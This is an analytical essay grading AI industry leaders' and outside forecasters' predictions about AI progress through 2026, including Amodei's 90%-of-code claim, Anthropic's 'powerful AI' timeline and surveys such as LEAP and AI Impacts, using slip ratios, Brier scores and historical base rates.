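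He also didn't say what counts as code. A simple script can produce a million useless lines in seconds, so a count of all lines ever generated would tell us almost nothing. A better measure is merged code, which someone has accepted into a company's shared programs. This excludes short scripts that an engineer runs once and throws away. Those scripts are useful, and AI writes a great many of them, but few people would include them in an engineer's output.

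In September 2025, as the six months ran out, Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. He complained that people thought the prediction had failed because Anthropic hadn't fired 90% of its engineers. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. Newspapers reported that answer, but when Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei said this was true on many teams, "not uniformly".

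Greenblatt investigated the claim later that month. From public statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees, he estimated that AI wrote about 90% of merged code on a minority of teams and about 50% across the company. If one-off scripts counted too, the share would be closer to 90% than to 50%. He concluded that the prediction had probably failed and that Amodei should have admitted it. Readers can't check the private conversations, and Greenblatt had expected the prediction to fail.

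Anthropic later published a figure that supports Greenblatt. *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Unless the share had fallen since the previous October, it can't have been 90% then. The figure is still Anthropic's own measurement, but Greenblatt had said that he would trust a precise figure in an official document far more than an offhand remark from the company's chief executive.

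May 2026 was 14 months after the prediction. If "over 80%" means less than 90%, which is how most people would use the phrase, the slip ratio had by then reached

14 / 6 ≈ 2.3

measured against the later end of Amodei's range. Measured against the middle of the range, four and a half months, it was 3.1. Both are lower bounds, because the 90% mark was still ahead.

Log-odds, which suit percentages approaching a ceiling, give a rough estimate of the final ratio. The log-odds are 0 at 50%, 1.39 at 80% and 2.20 at 90%. The figure for merged code went from 50% to 80% in about seven months, so its log-odds rose by about 0.2 a month. At that pace, it would reach 90% after another four months, in September 2026. That would be 18 months after the prediction, a slip ratio of 3. Greenblatt had guessed in October that Amodei's prediction would take nine to 15 months to come true, so he was probably a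 little too optimistic as well. The calculation combines one outsider's estimate with one company figure, and the two may not cover the same code.

Greenblatt also scored the prediction in bits, a measure that rewards forecasters for giving a high probability to what then happens. He read "three to six months" as a 65% chance of success within six months, which leaves a 35% chance of failure. Suppose a sceptic had put the chance of failure at 80%. When the prediction failed, the sceptic beat Amodei by

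log₂(0.80 / 0.35) ≈ 1.2 bits

Greenblatt thinks his own forecast would have beaten Amodei's by a little over one bit, which means he gave the actual outcome roughly twice the probability that Amodei did. A good forecaster can easily lose that much on a single question through bad luck.

The programmer and writer John Gruber was more forgiving. On the anniversary, in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), he admitted he had saved the quotation to laugh at. But by then he thought AI might well be writing 90% or more of all new lines of code in the world. This was a guess, and it counted every line that anyone generates, the measure Taylor had dismissed as uninteresting. Gruber faulted Amodei mainly for being facile.

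We can't tell from these figures how much faster Anthropic's engineers work. Suppose an engineer spends 40% of the working day writing code, and AI does 90% of that instantly. The engineer saves 36% of the day and works about 1.6 times as fast. Greenblatt guessed that engineers would work less than twice as fast if AI wrote 90% of their code, partly because people ask for a lot of low-value code once it takes them no effort. One reader of his post replied that good companies check code before they merge it, and would have been surprised by a speedup of less than fourfold. The prediction could therefore have come true exactly on time without settling how much faster engineers work, which is what employers and programmers cared about.

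Amodei defended his March 2025 prediction in October 2025 and made a different, much larger one in January 2026. Critics have accused him of simply moving the deadline, and Webmatrices' *The Rolling Six Months* (2026) describes the three statements as one prediction made three times. In January, he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI would take over most of software engineers' work within six to 12 months, according to Zero Shot Press' *The Chorus of Warnings*. Other chief executives on the panel disagreed. That range ends in January 2027. OpenAI's finding that people remained central to its research in October doesn't suggest he will be right, though it concerns a different company.

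### Taylor's tally and Todd's rule

Taylor and Todd both reviewed many predictions and reached verdicts that seem to conflict. Around New Year 2026, Taylor found that predictions about 2025 had mostly overestimated AI. In October 2026, Todd wrote that nearly everyone had underestimated it. He thought company leaders were the main exception, but only a little too optimistic. His rule of thumb was that whatever they said would happen in six months would happen in six to 18 months.

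Taylor graded eleven predictions about 2025. Nine were false or mostly false, and eight of those overestimated AI's progress. One forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve one of the seven famous Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. Another expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, but the best model reached 37.2%. In the ninth, Taylor herself had thought that AI might solve a particular word puzzle but would probably still fail at something similar that people find easy. She later judged that she had underestimated its progress. Marcus made the only fully correct prediction, that no system would manage more than four tasks on a list of ten difficult ones.

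Only two of the eleven predictions in Taylor's tally, Musk's and Amodei's, came from people who run AI companies. Most of the others came from independent researchers and enthusiasts on social media. The tally is therefore decent evidence about people who make striking predictions online, but very weak evidence about company leaders.

She also warned of a selection effect, since people who expect little to happen soon rarely make notable predictions about next year. This effect can be large even if forecasters as a group are unbiased. Suppose an event will happen in 24 months and experts' guesses are spread evenly between six months and 42. Their average guess is right. But if newspapers report only guesses of a year or less, the reported guesses average nine months, and the event seems to take 2.7 times as long as experts predicted.

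This problem is worse in other collections. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* lists 44 failed predictions going back to the 1950s, including six from Musk and two each from Amodei, Altman and Zuckerberg. Because the list includes no successes, readers can't calculate a base rate from it. Musk might have more failures than Altman because he is a worse forecaster or because he makes more predictions.

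The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) focuses on the "loudest" predictions, including successes. By September 2026 it had settled five, and the only one to come true was a bet by an outsider, Eliezer Yudkowsky, that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four failures were Musk's, Altman's and Amodei's from the table above and one by Geoffrey Hinton, who was working for Google when he made it. Four failures are limited evidence of poor forecasting, because if each prediction had a 40% chance of coming true, all four would still fail about 13% of the time (0.6⁴), even without any preference for loud ones.

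Much of the disagreement between Taylor and Todd comes from how they count. If a leader predicts something will take six months and it takes nine, Taylor counts the prediction as a failure, while Todd counts it as slightly too optimistic. Todd also had almost ten more months of evidence, and several things that had not happened by the end of 2025 happened in that time. And he was comparing leaders with other forecasters, whose forecasts had often been far too low.

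Under Todd's rule, company forecasts have slip ratios between 1 and 3, meaning they come true after one to three times the stated period. The 90% prediction fits, but only at the slow end of that range. Murati's and Schrittwieser's forecasts came true in less than the stated time, faster than the rule predicts. It is too early to test the rule on the long-range misses. Musk's forecast was for about 21 months, so a ratio of 3 would give him until the middle of 2029. Todd stated the rule for six-month forecasts, and nobody has shown that it holds for forecasts of several years.

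The rule also doesn't work for every failed prediction. Suleyman expected hallucinations to be largely gone within two and a half years. Shortly after that deadline, Marcus pointed out that they were still a serious problem, and the evidence on errors in the previous section shows slow, uneven improvement. Suleyman's prediction may have failed because he misunderstood how hard the problem was, rather than because he was impatient. In that case, tripling his time estimate would give false confidence in the new date.

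Sceptics' forecasts also need to be checked against what happened. Marcus was right about 2025, but Todd reports that Marcus also called a forecast by Eric Schmidt "pure fantasy". Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had predicted in July 2025 that AI would make great advances in mathematics. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in the field.

Mathematics is also where OpenAI was too cautious. Its expectation of "very small discoveries" in 2026 isn't in the table, because the year hasn't ended, but it has already come true many times over. Altman wrote in June 2025 that 2026 would probably bring systems capable of novel insights, which has also come true. In September OpenAI claimed to have solved a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow, though Todd notes that full validation could take years. Then Claude and the mathematician Levent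 Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*. Their proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic has used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Here, believing OpenAI would have been more accurate than automatically discounting everything it said.

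### Predictions about technology and predictions about society

In 2026 Altman said that OpenAI had been "roughly right" about technology and "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects. Wolfe (2026), in *A.I. Predictions Failing To Come True*, takes the remark from a Wall Street Journal article on technology executives who had become more cheerful about jobs. An admission of error usually deserves some trust, but this one is also convenient for Altman because it credits OpenAI with understanding its product and reassures people who fear for their jobs.

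The table weakly supports his verdict. Seven of the predictions are mainly about what AI can do, and four of those were hits or probable hits. The other four predictions are about how much work people hand over to AI, and only Zuckerberg's, about Meta's code, probably came true. If the kind of prediction made no difference, a split at least this lopsided in favour of predictions about what AI can do would still occur by chance about a third of the time.

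A better argument for expecting the difference is that a prediction about use comes true only if the technology arrives on time and people then adopt it on time. If the technology has a 60% chance of arriving on time, and adoption has a 60% chance of being on time once the technology exists, the prediction has a 36% chance of coming true. Companies must also fit the new tool into their accounts, security rules and training, and its developer has little control over that.

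The first half of Altman's prediction about agents came true, as they did begin to do real work in 2025, above all in programming. The second half, that they would "materially change the output of companies", failed for most companies. In a survey of 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries by the accounting firm PwC, 56% reported neither higher revenue nor lower costs from AI, according to Thubron in *AI hype meets reality as majority of CEOs report no financial returns*. Only 12% reported both, and 22% said their costs had gone up. The survey doesn't test Altman's exact words, because it covered AI in general and money rather than agents and output. He also never said how many companies he had in mind, and if a few software firms are enough, the prediction came true.

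Little had changed by October 2026, when the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo wrote that AI had brought "zero financial payoff" to American companies outside the technology industry. Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026) reports that he saw no sign of faster productivity growth either. PwC's respondents expected better results than they had seen so far, and almost three-quarters thought AI would raise their profits significantly within a year.

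Yet companies keep buying AI. Todd puts Anthropic's annualised revenue in September 2026 at around $65 billion. *AI 2027*, an unusually aggressive scenario, had projected $38 billion for the largest AI company at that date. Spending, at least on Anthropic, has therefore exceeded forecasts, and the economic forecasts that did badly were the ones about what customers would gain.

Graders can also confuse the two kinds of prediction. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning, the method behind today's AI, would outperform them within five years. The AI Forecast Ledger graded this a miss because the number of American radiologists had grown from 30,723 to 36,024. That growth shows that his advice was bad, but not whether software could read scans better than a radiologist by 2021, which was his forecast. AI forecasts may owe much of their poor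 reputation to graders who judge claims about machines by what happened to workers.

Predictions about jobs are the hardest to grade, and the deadlines for the most important ones haven't passed. In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs in one to five years, a period that ends in 2030. By the summer of 2026 he was instead emphasising that firms could do the same work with fewer resources. David Autor, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested that AI executives may have changed their tone because they noticed the labour market wasn't changing as fast as they had expected, or because they realised it was bad business to say their product would destroy the economy. Wolfe thinks a wish to create hype may also have influenced the earlier warnings.

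Employers' explanations don't prove that AI caused their job cuts. Jack Dorsey credited "intelligence tools" when he cut the staff of his payments company, Block, by half in February 2026, but Wolfe suspects that some of those employees weren't producing much. Executives who hired too many people have a reason to blame AI, because investors would rather hear about efficiency than past mistakes. Zero Shot Press cites a count of 55,000 job cuts in 2025 that American employers attributed to AI. Even if every attribution was honest, those cuts are a small fraction of the roughly 20 million layoffs and dismissals in the United States in an ordinary year.

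Richard Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, separates the claim that AI will improve very fast from the claim that it will transform the world. He thinks that people who made the first claim have clearly been right, and that their success makes the lack of disruption more puzzling. The disruption may just be late. Predictions about society might have a larger slip ratio than predictions about technology, but too few of those about society have come true to measure it.

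### Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI"

Of the company forecasts due soon, Anthropic's is the largest. In March 2025 it told the White House, "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark confirmed in September 2025 that this was still roughly the company's view. Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, calls Anthropic the only AI company with an official timeline for AGI.

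Anthropic attributed the forecast to Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, but the essay, published in October 2024, was less definite. It said powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Three months later in Davos, Amodei said that by 2026 or 2027 "we will have" systems broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things, as Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports. Less than half a year after the essay, the forecast had become the company's official expectation. The letter to the White House could clearly prove wrong, whereas the essay said only what might happen.

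The letter lists four abilities. Powerful AI would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners intellectually in most disciplines, use every computer interface a human worker can, and work through complex tasks on its own for hours, days or even weeks. It would also be able to act in the physical world, for example by controlling laboratory equipment.

The first ability has come much closer since the autumn. A system that helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis is working at the level of the best mathematicians, at least in one part of mathematics. But Anthropic wrote "most disciplines", and proofs are unusual in that a computer can check them. Anthropic's staff were far from certain that the same would happen in the sciences. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #191*, 58% of them expected, shortly before the proof, that Claude would make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2027. Mowshowitz thought the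 figure should have been above 95%. But as one LessWrong commenter noted, the forecast doesn't require such a discovery. Prizewinning work takes years, and Anthropic's letter predicted only that a system could do work that takes a laureate hours, days or weeks.

The other abilities are further behind. Models don't yet seem able to use every interface, since METR found that their time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter when they have to operate a computer by sight. They can now do tasks of several hours on METR's tests, but they fail often enough on OpenAI's real research that they are still a long way from being able to take over weeks of work. Naam argues that real work is far messier than the tasks in tests like METR's, which have to be clear enough for a machine to grade.

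Amodei's estimate seems to have moved. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he wrote that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws held for "only a year or two longer", which means June 2027 to June 2028 if counted from publication. If the original deadline was the end of March 2027, 24 months after the letter, the new dates imply a slip ratio between 1.1 and 1.6. That would be a modest delay for such a large claim, and well inside Todd's range. But Amodei didn't present it as a revision, and one could argue that he never meant "a year or two" to be exact.

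In October 2025, Greenblatt was less bothered by an overly aggressive forecast than by the possibility that Anthropic would not admit it was wrong, or would admit it late instead of revising the date during 2026. He also wanted the company to publish forecasts for the next three to 12 months, with clear tests so that outsiders could see whether it was on course. He praised Amodei for making specific predictions, since criticism might discourage other leaders from making them.

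The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic makes it unwise to dismiss the forecast outright. According to Zvi, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 15% to 30% in 2026. Zvi thinks that simply extending the new pace puts fully automated AI research less than a year away. Greenblatt was right about the 90% prediction, but a few months later he was probably too low on the more important question of how much AI speeds up research.

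To count the prediction as correct, a fair grader would need evidence by the end of March 2027 that a single system has all four abilities. On the public evidence of November 2026, the prediction looks likely to fail. An unreleased model could still meet it, but outsiders would have to rely on Anthropic's own account of that model, as they did when Amodei said the 90% prediction was "absolutely true".

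## How outside forecasters did over the same years

Six of the eleven company predictions in the previous section failed. Several organisations collected forecasts over the same years from people with nothing to sell. Most of those forecasts were wrong in the other direction, because AI improved faster than the forecasters expected, so readers can't simply follow them instead.

### Test scores

Between June and October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. Its 169 participants were either specialists in fields such as AI and nuclear weapons or superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. Most of the superforecasters had finished in the top 2% of an earlier tournament on world politics sponsored by an American intelligence agency. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy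 in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the participants on the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025.

Language models did much better than either group had expected. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| AI result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
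|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The participants weren't cautious about every technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected it to cost $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50.

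Across all 38 questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a formula that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was far more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the formula either. This supports relying on measured trends, though many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly and are easy to extrapolate.

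Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked its followers to predict what would happen in AI during 2025, and 421 responded. About three-quarters of them claimed professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group was unusually bullish about AI progress. Epoch AI compared the group's median forecasts with the results.

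| Measure | Known at the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = human experts' baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (bugs in real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
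| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. Measured in log-odds, respondents expected about twice as much progress as there was on SWE-bench Verified and about half as much as there was on Cybench. Many thought companies would avoid reporting high Cybench scores, because a model that wins cybersecurity contests might also be good at attacking real systems. On SWE-bench Verified, they reasonably expected companies to tune their models to the test and scores to climb until the benchmark was saturated, but the scores stopped short of that.

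They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. Many respondents had doubted that a model could give much help to someone with only basic training. One miss is weak evidence of poor judgement, since events with a 30% chance happen fairly often.

The Forecasting Research Institute began a longer exercise in June 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It surveys 339 experts from companies, universities and policy organisations every month, alongside superforecasters and members of the public (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Some of the experts are not outsiders, as the institute counted 20 of the 76 industry panellists at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

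The median expert on the panel expected the best FrontierMath score to reach 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Todd reports that AI reached 94% in September 2026. The panel was even further off on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026. The survey ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, and Todd puts the best score at 53% by the end of that year, days after the survey closed. Some panellists probably relied on results that were already out of date.

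In a later survey, opened on 20 April 2026, LEAP asked respondents to predict the longest time horizon at 80% success that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

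Superforecasters may have underestimated AI's progress at forecasting too. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares people's and models' predictions of real events. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters' score by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had probably caught up already. Good Judgment, which isn't neutral because it sells superforecasters' services, objects that the questions settled so far are mostly short-term ones with plenty of data, which favor AI, and that the benchmark doesn't let superforecasters work in teams.

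### Revenue, work and public opinion

Revenue was the AI Digest respondents' largest miss. The survey gave them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, calculated with OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true total by December was about $6.4 billion. Many expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but even tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, far below the actual $30.4 billion. According to Todd, superforecasters later underestimated revenue too. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

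Forecasters made the opposite mistake about public concern, overestimating how much it would grow. The AI Digest respondents expected the share of Americans who named technology as the country's most important problem to grow about fivefold, but it grew by about half. Some had predicted that job losses and safety fears would alarm voters in 2025. People who follow AI closely enough to answer a long survey about it probably overestimate how much other people think about it.

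The forecasts about work were closer. Most LEAP panellists expected AI to assist with about 4% of work in the United States by the end of 2025, and Todd gives the actual figure as 5.7%. This forecast was also too low, but the panel had started from a poor estimate. The organisers had told panellists that the share was 2% in late 2024, a figure from an early version of a study whose later version implied about 4.1%, with a wide margin of error. The panellists therefore expected use to double, when it probably grew by about 40%.

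Todd adds that he and most other forecasters expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and there has been none.

Forecasters showed a similar pattern before ChatGPT existed. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed 69 questions from a contest that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019 on the forecasting site Metaculus. The site's users underestimated progress on benchmarks, but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures such as technology companies' market values, though that difference could easily have been chance. Prieto doubts that all of these measures are informative about AI. Many of the supercomputers in the computing questions, for example, run scientific simulations rather than train models.

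### AI researchers' long-range dates

Since 2016, the AI Impacts project has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI journals and conferences. It ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the project sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 responses. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because their companies now publish less in those journals and conferences.

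The survey asked researchers when there would be an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2016 the answer was 2061, and in 2022 it was almost the same. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2,778 researchers surveyed in 2023 gave 2047. By December 2024 the date was 2042. The expected wait shrank from 45 years to 18 in eight years. An unbiased group should revise its dates later about as often as earlier, so repeated revisions in one direction suggest that the older dates were too late. But different people answered each time, and most of the change came in a single jump after ChatGPT appeared.

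The wording of the question matters even more. Researchers in the 2024 survey gave even odds that machines could fully automate every occupation by 2098, 56 years later than their date for every task. Since occupations consist of tasks, machines that could do every task could presumably do every job soon afterwards, so at least one of these dates must be a poor guide to what the researchers believe. The gap in the 2023 survey was more than 69 years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

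We can't grade the main question for decades, but we can apparently grade one of the narrower ones now. Todd reports that the median researcher in December 2024 expected AI to solve a great unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one. If its proof holds, something researchers expected to take about 30 years took less than two, a slip ratio of about 0.06. LEAP's experts expected it sooner, giving a 60% chance by 2040, but their question also counted substantial help from AI.

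AI researchers haven't always underestimated the pace of progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked twelve milestones from the 2016 survey of 352 experts. The experts had predicted six of them too early and six too late, and only one outcome fell outside their 90% range. They had expected AI to beat people at the video game Angry Birds by the time of the check, but it hadn't.

### *AI 2027* and Todd's own forecasts

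The scenario *AI 2027* predicted far faster progress than any of these surveys. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted. At that pace, an event the scenario put 12 months away would take about 18 months, a slip ratio of 1.5. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised the figure to about 75%, which lowers the ratio to 1.3.

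The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would reach 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Progress on METR's 80% time horizon was 1.04 times as fast as the forecasters' model had implied, but only 0.66 times as fast as a graph they had published, which contained an error.

The authors graded themselves, so the numbers are more trustworthy than the verdicts on the story. For instance, they had predicted that programming agents would take instructions through workplace chat programs such as Slack. They judged this right in spirit, although they didn't think many people used agents that way.

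Progress at 65% of the scenario's pace would move its rapid takeoff from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of programming was 2029. Mother Jones reported that by November he expected an intelligence explosion in 2027 after all. Even Kokotajlo, who wrote one of the more accurate forecasts, changed his mind by about two years within nine months.

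Todd graded his own forecasts, and both of his clear misses underestimated AI progress. When he joined LEAP in August 2025, he predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, but AI reached about 40% a year earlier. About eight months before Todd made his forecast, the AI Digest respondents had predicted 40% for the end of 2025. On LiveCodeBench Pro he predicted 23%, which was above the panel's average but less than half of AI's score by the end of 2025. He also gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a major open mathematics problem by December 2027.

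His other formal forecasts have held up better. He predicted an 80% time horizon of six hours by the end of 2026, twice what most panellists expected, and thinks that is still on track. His one forecast that may prove too high is $225 billion in annualised revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026.

Todd blames two mistakes: expecting a pace somewhere between the old trend and the faster one, and thinking in percentage points instead of log-odds. He says he had corrected both by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved afterwards.

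### Why so many forecasts were too slow

LEAP's time-horizon forecasts are good evidence for the first of Todd's mistakes. Going from 1.5 hours to the median expert's forecast of 3.4 hours takes log₂(3.4/1.5) ≈ 1.18 doublings. The survey opened 255 days before the end of 2026, so the forecast implied one doubling every 216 days. The panellists may not have calculated this rate, but it is very close to METR's doubling time of 207 days for 2019 to early 2025. By April 2026, METR had been publishing much faster rates for months.

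The same experts expected an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2030. Even if the old trend continued from Mythos Preview's 3 hours and 6 minutes in May 2026, the horizon would reach eight hours in about February 2027. So the experts expected progress to slow well below its historical rate. They may have had reasons, such as limits on chips and electricity, but few of those limits were likely to matter within a year.

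Thinking in percentage points can explain misses on benchmarks with low starting scores, but not the misses on revenue or time horizons, which have no maximum. Neither of Todd's mistakes explains why Metaculus users underestimated benchmark scores before the pace changed in 2024.

Part of the explanation may be that forecasters habitually expect little change. This usually works better than expecting upheaval, because most dramatic events that people ask about don't happen. In the 2022 tournament, individuals also failed to beat a formula that predicted no change. Superforecasters built their reputations on questions about politics, where expecting little change works, and they did worse than the specialists on the AI benchmarks.

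Researchers usually publish a new benchmark when current models do badly on it, and AI companies then work to raise their scores. Forecasters who judge only how hard the questions look will overlook this effort. It also helps explain why the same forecasters could underestimate how fast test scores would rise and overestimate how fast public concern would, since no company is trying to make voters worry about AI.

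### Were company leaders better forecasters?

Todd thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that most other groups were too pessimistic. But the two groups rarely answered the same question, so this doesn't show that the leaders forecast better. For example, Schrittwieser's prediction of eight-hour tasks by mid-2026 came true at 50% success, while LEAP's median expert expected such tasks by 2030 at 80% success, so both forecasts could turn out to be right.

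Leaders also rarely give probabilities, which makes their accuracy hard to score. A common measure is the Brier score, the average of

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the probability that the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and anyone can score 0.25 by answering 50% every time. Suppose we read each of the eleven company predictions as a claim of 70% probability. Five came true in some form, so the leaders' score is (5 × 0.09 + 6 × 0.49) / 11 ≈ 0.31, which is worse than answering 50% every time. If we treat the tournament's four AI results as yes-or-no questions, the specialists score about 0.58 and the superforecasters about 0.82, which is much worse still.

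That comparison is unfair to the outsiders, because all four of those events happened. Someone who knew nothing about AI and gave each a 90% chance would have scored 0.01, but would have been badly wrong giving the same odds to cheap green hydrogen. People who always say "soon" look wise if progress happens to speed up. Many of the forecasts for 2025 and 2026 also depended on whether the faster pace would last, so a forecaster who got ten benchmarks right may have made only one good guess.

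How good the leaders' record looks also depends on which leaders are included. Gizmodo notes that Suleyman called the pursuit of superintelligence "absurd" and that Benioff compared the excitement about AGI to "hypnosis". If readers remember only the leaders who predicted rapid progress, the group will seem to have had more foresight than it did.

Comparing people who answered the same questions is more informative. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences, rarely statistically significant, between LEAP's panellists from industry and its computer scientists, economists and policy experts. If inside knowledge made a large difference, the industry panellists should have stood out. But only about a quarter of them worked at the five companies, and few of those are likely to have known their employer's most secret results. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected machines to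 outperform people by 2030 predicted the benchmarks no better than those who expected it later.

The panel survey also covered the leaders' boldest claims, but the answers are easy to misread. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a "rapid" scenario by 2030, the one closest to what some company leaders predict. Critics pointed out, in the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, that panellists had estimated how many of their fellow panellists would choose that scenario in 2030. Someone who expects 23% of the panel to choose it may be almost certain that the majority won't. The institute corrected its wording.

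Outsiders have the better record on the economy so far. Altman suggested that agents might materially change companies' output in 2025, while most forecasters correctly expected growth and employment to continue much as before. This was fairly easy to predict, since national statistics seldom change much in 18 months. But outsiders have underestimated AI companies' revenue, the economic measure that has changed fastest.

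## How comparable predictions fared in other times and industries

Eleven company predictions are too few for a reliable base rate. If a share *p* of *n* predictions came true, the usual margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Five successes in eleven predictions gives a margin of error of 29 percentage points, so the true rate for company leaders could be anywhere from about 16% to 74%. Researchers have scored much larger collections of predictions, but these concern other technologies, come from other decades or were made by people with nothing to sell.

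A base rate also depends heavily on the comparison class. Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code was a technology forecast, a computing forecast, a seller's claim about his own product and a claim that a machine would take over skilled work. The success rates of classes like these range from about 80% to almost zero. The cases in a narrow class are more similar to the prediction being judged, but there are fewer of them, and anyone who already has an opinion can probably find a class that supports it.

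### Technology forecasts since the 1960s

In 1967 the American futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. According to Muehlhauser (2017), Richard Albright later tested the list by having eight experts from industry and universities independently rate each forecast. The scale ran from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made the experts wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. A 3 meant that the innovation might still arrive. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% passed. The panel gave one of its best ratings to "pervasive business use of computers" and one of its worst to human hibernation lasting months.

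Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They wrote that some responsible expert would call each innovation very likely by 2000, and that they would probably agree in 90% to 95% of cases. Muehlhauser thinks they meant that 90 to 95 of the innovations would arrive. He also considers a milder reading, in which they gave each of those innovations perhaps a 65% to 90% chance. If they gave 92 of them a 75% chance each, they should still have expected at least 69 to arrive.

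A shorter list in the same book supports the stronger reading. It contains 25 "less likely" innovations, on which the authors would have accepted an even bet, "give or take a factor of five". That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. If they thought everything on the main list was likelier than that, they gave each item a chance above 83% and were badly overconfident.

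Computing forecasts did much better on the same test. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, sorted the 100 forecasts into nine fields and found that about 80% of those on computing and communication were correct, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. The overall 45% and the 80% come from the same list and the same panel, so they are not independent findings. If 20 of the forecasts were about computing, only about 36% of the other 80 came true.

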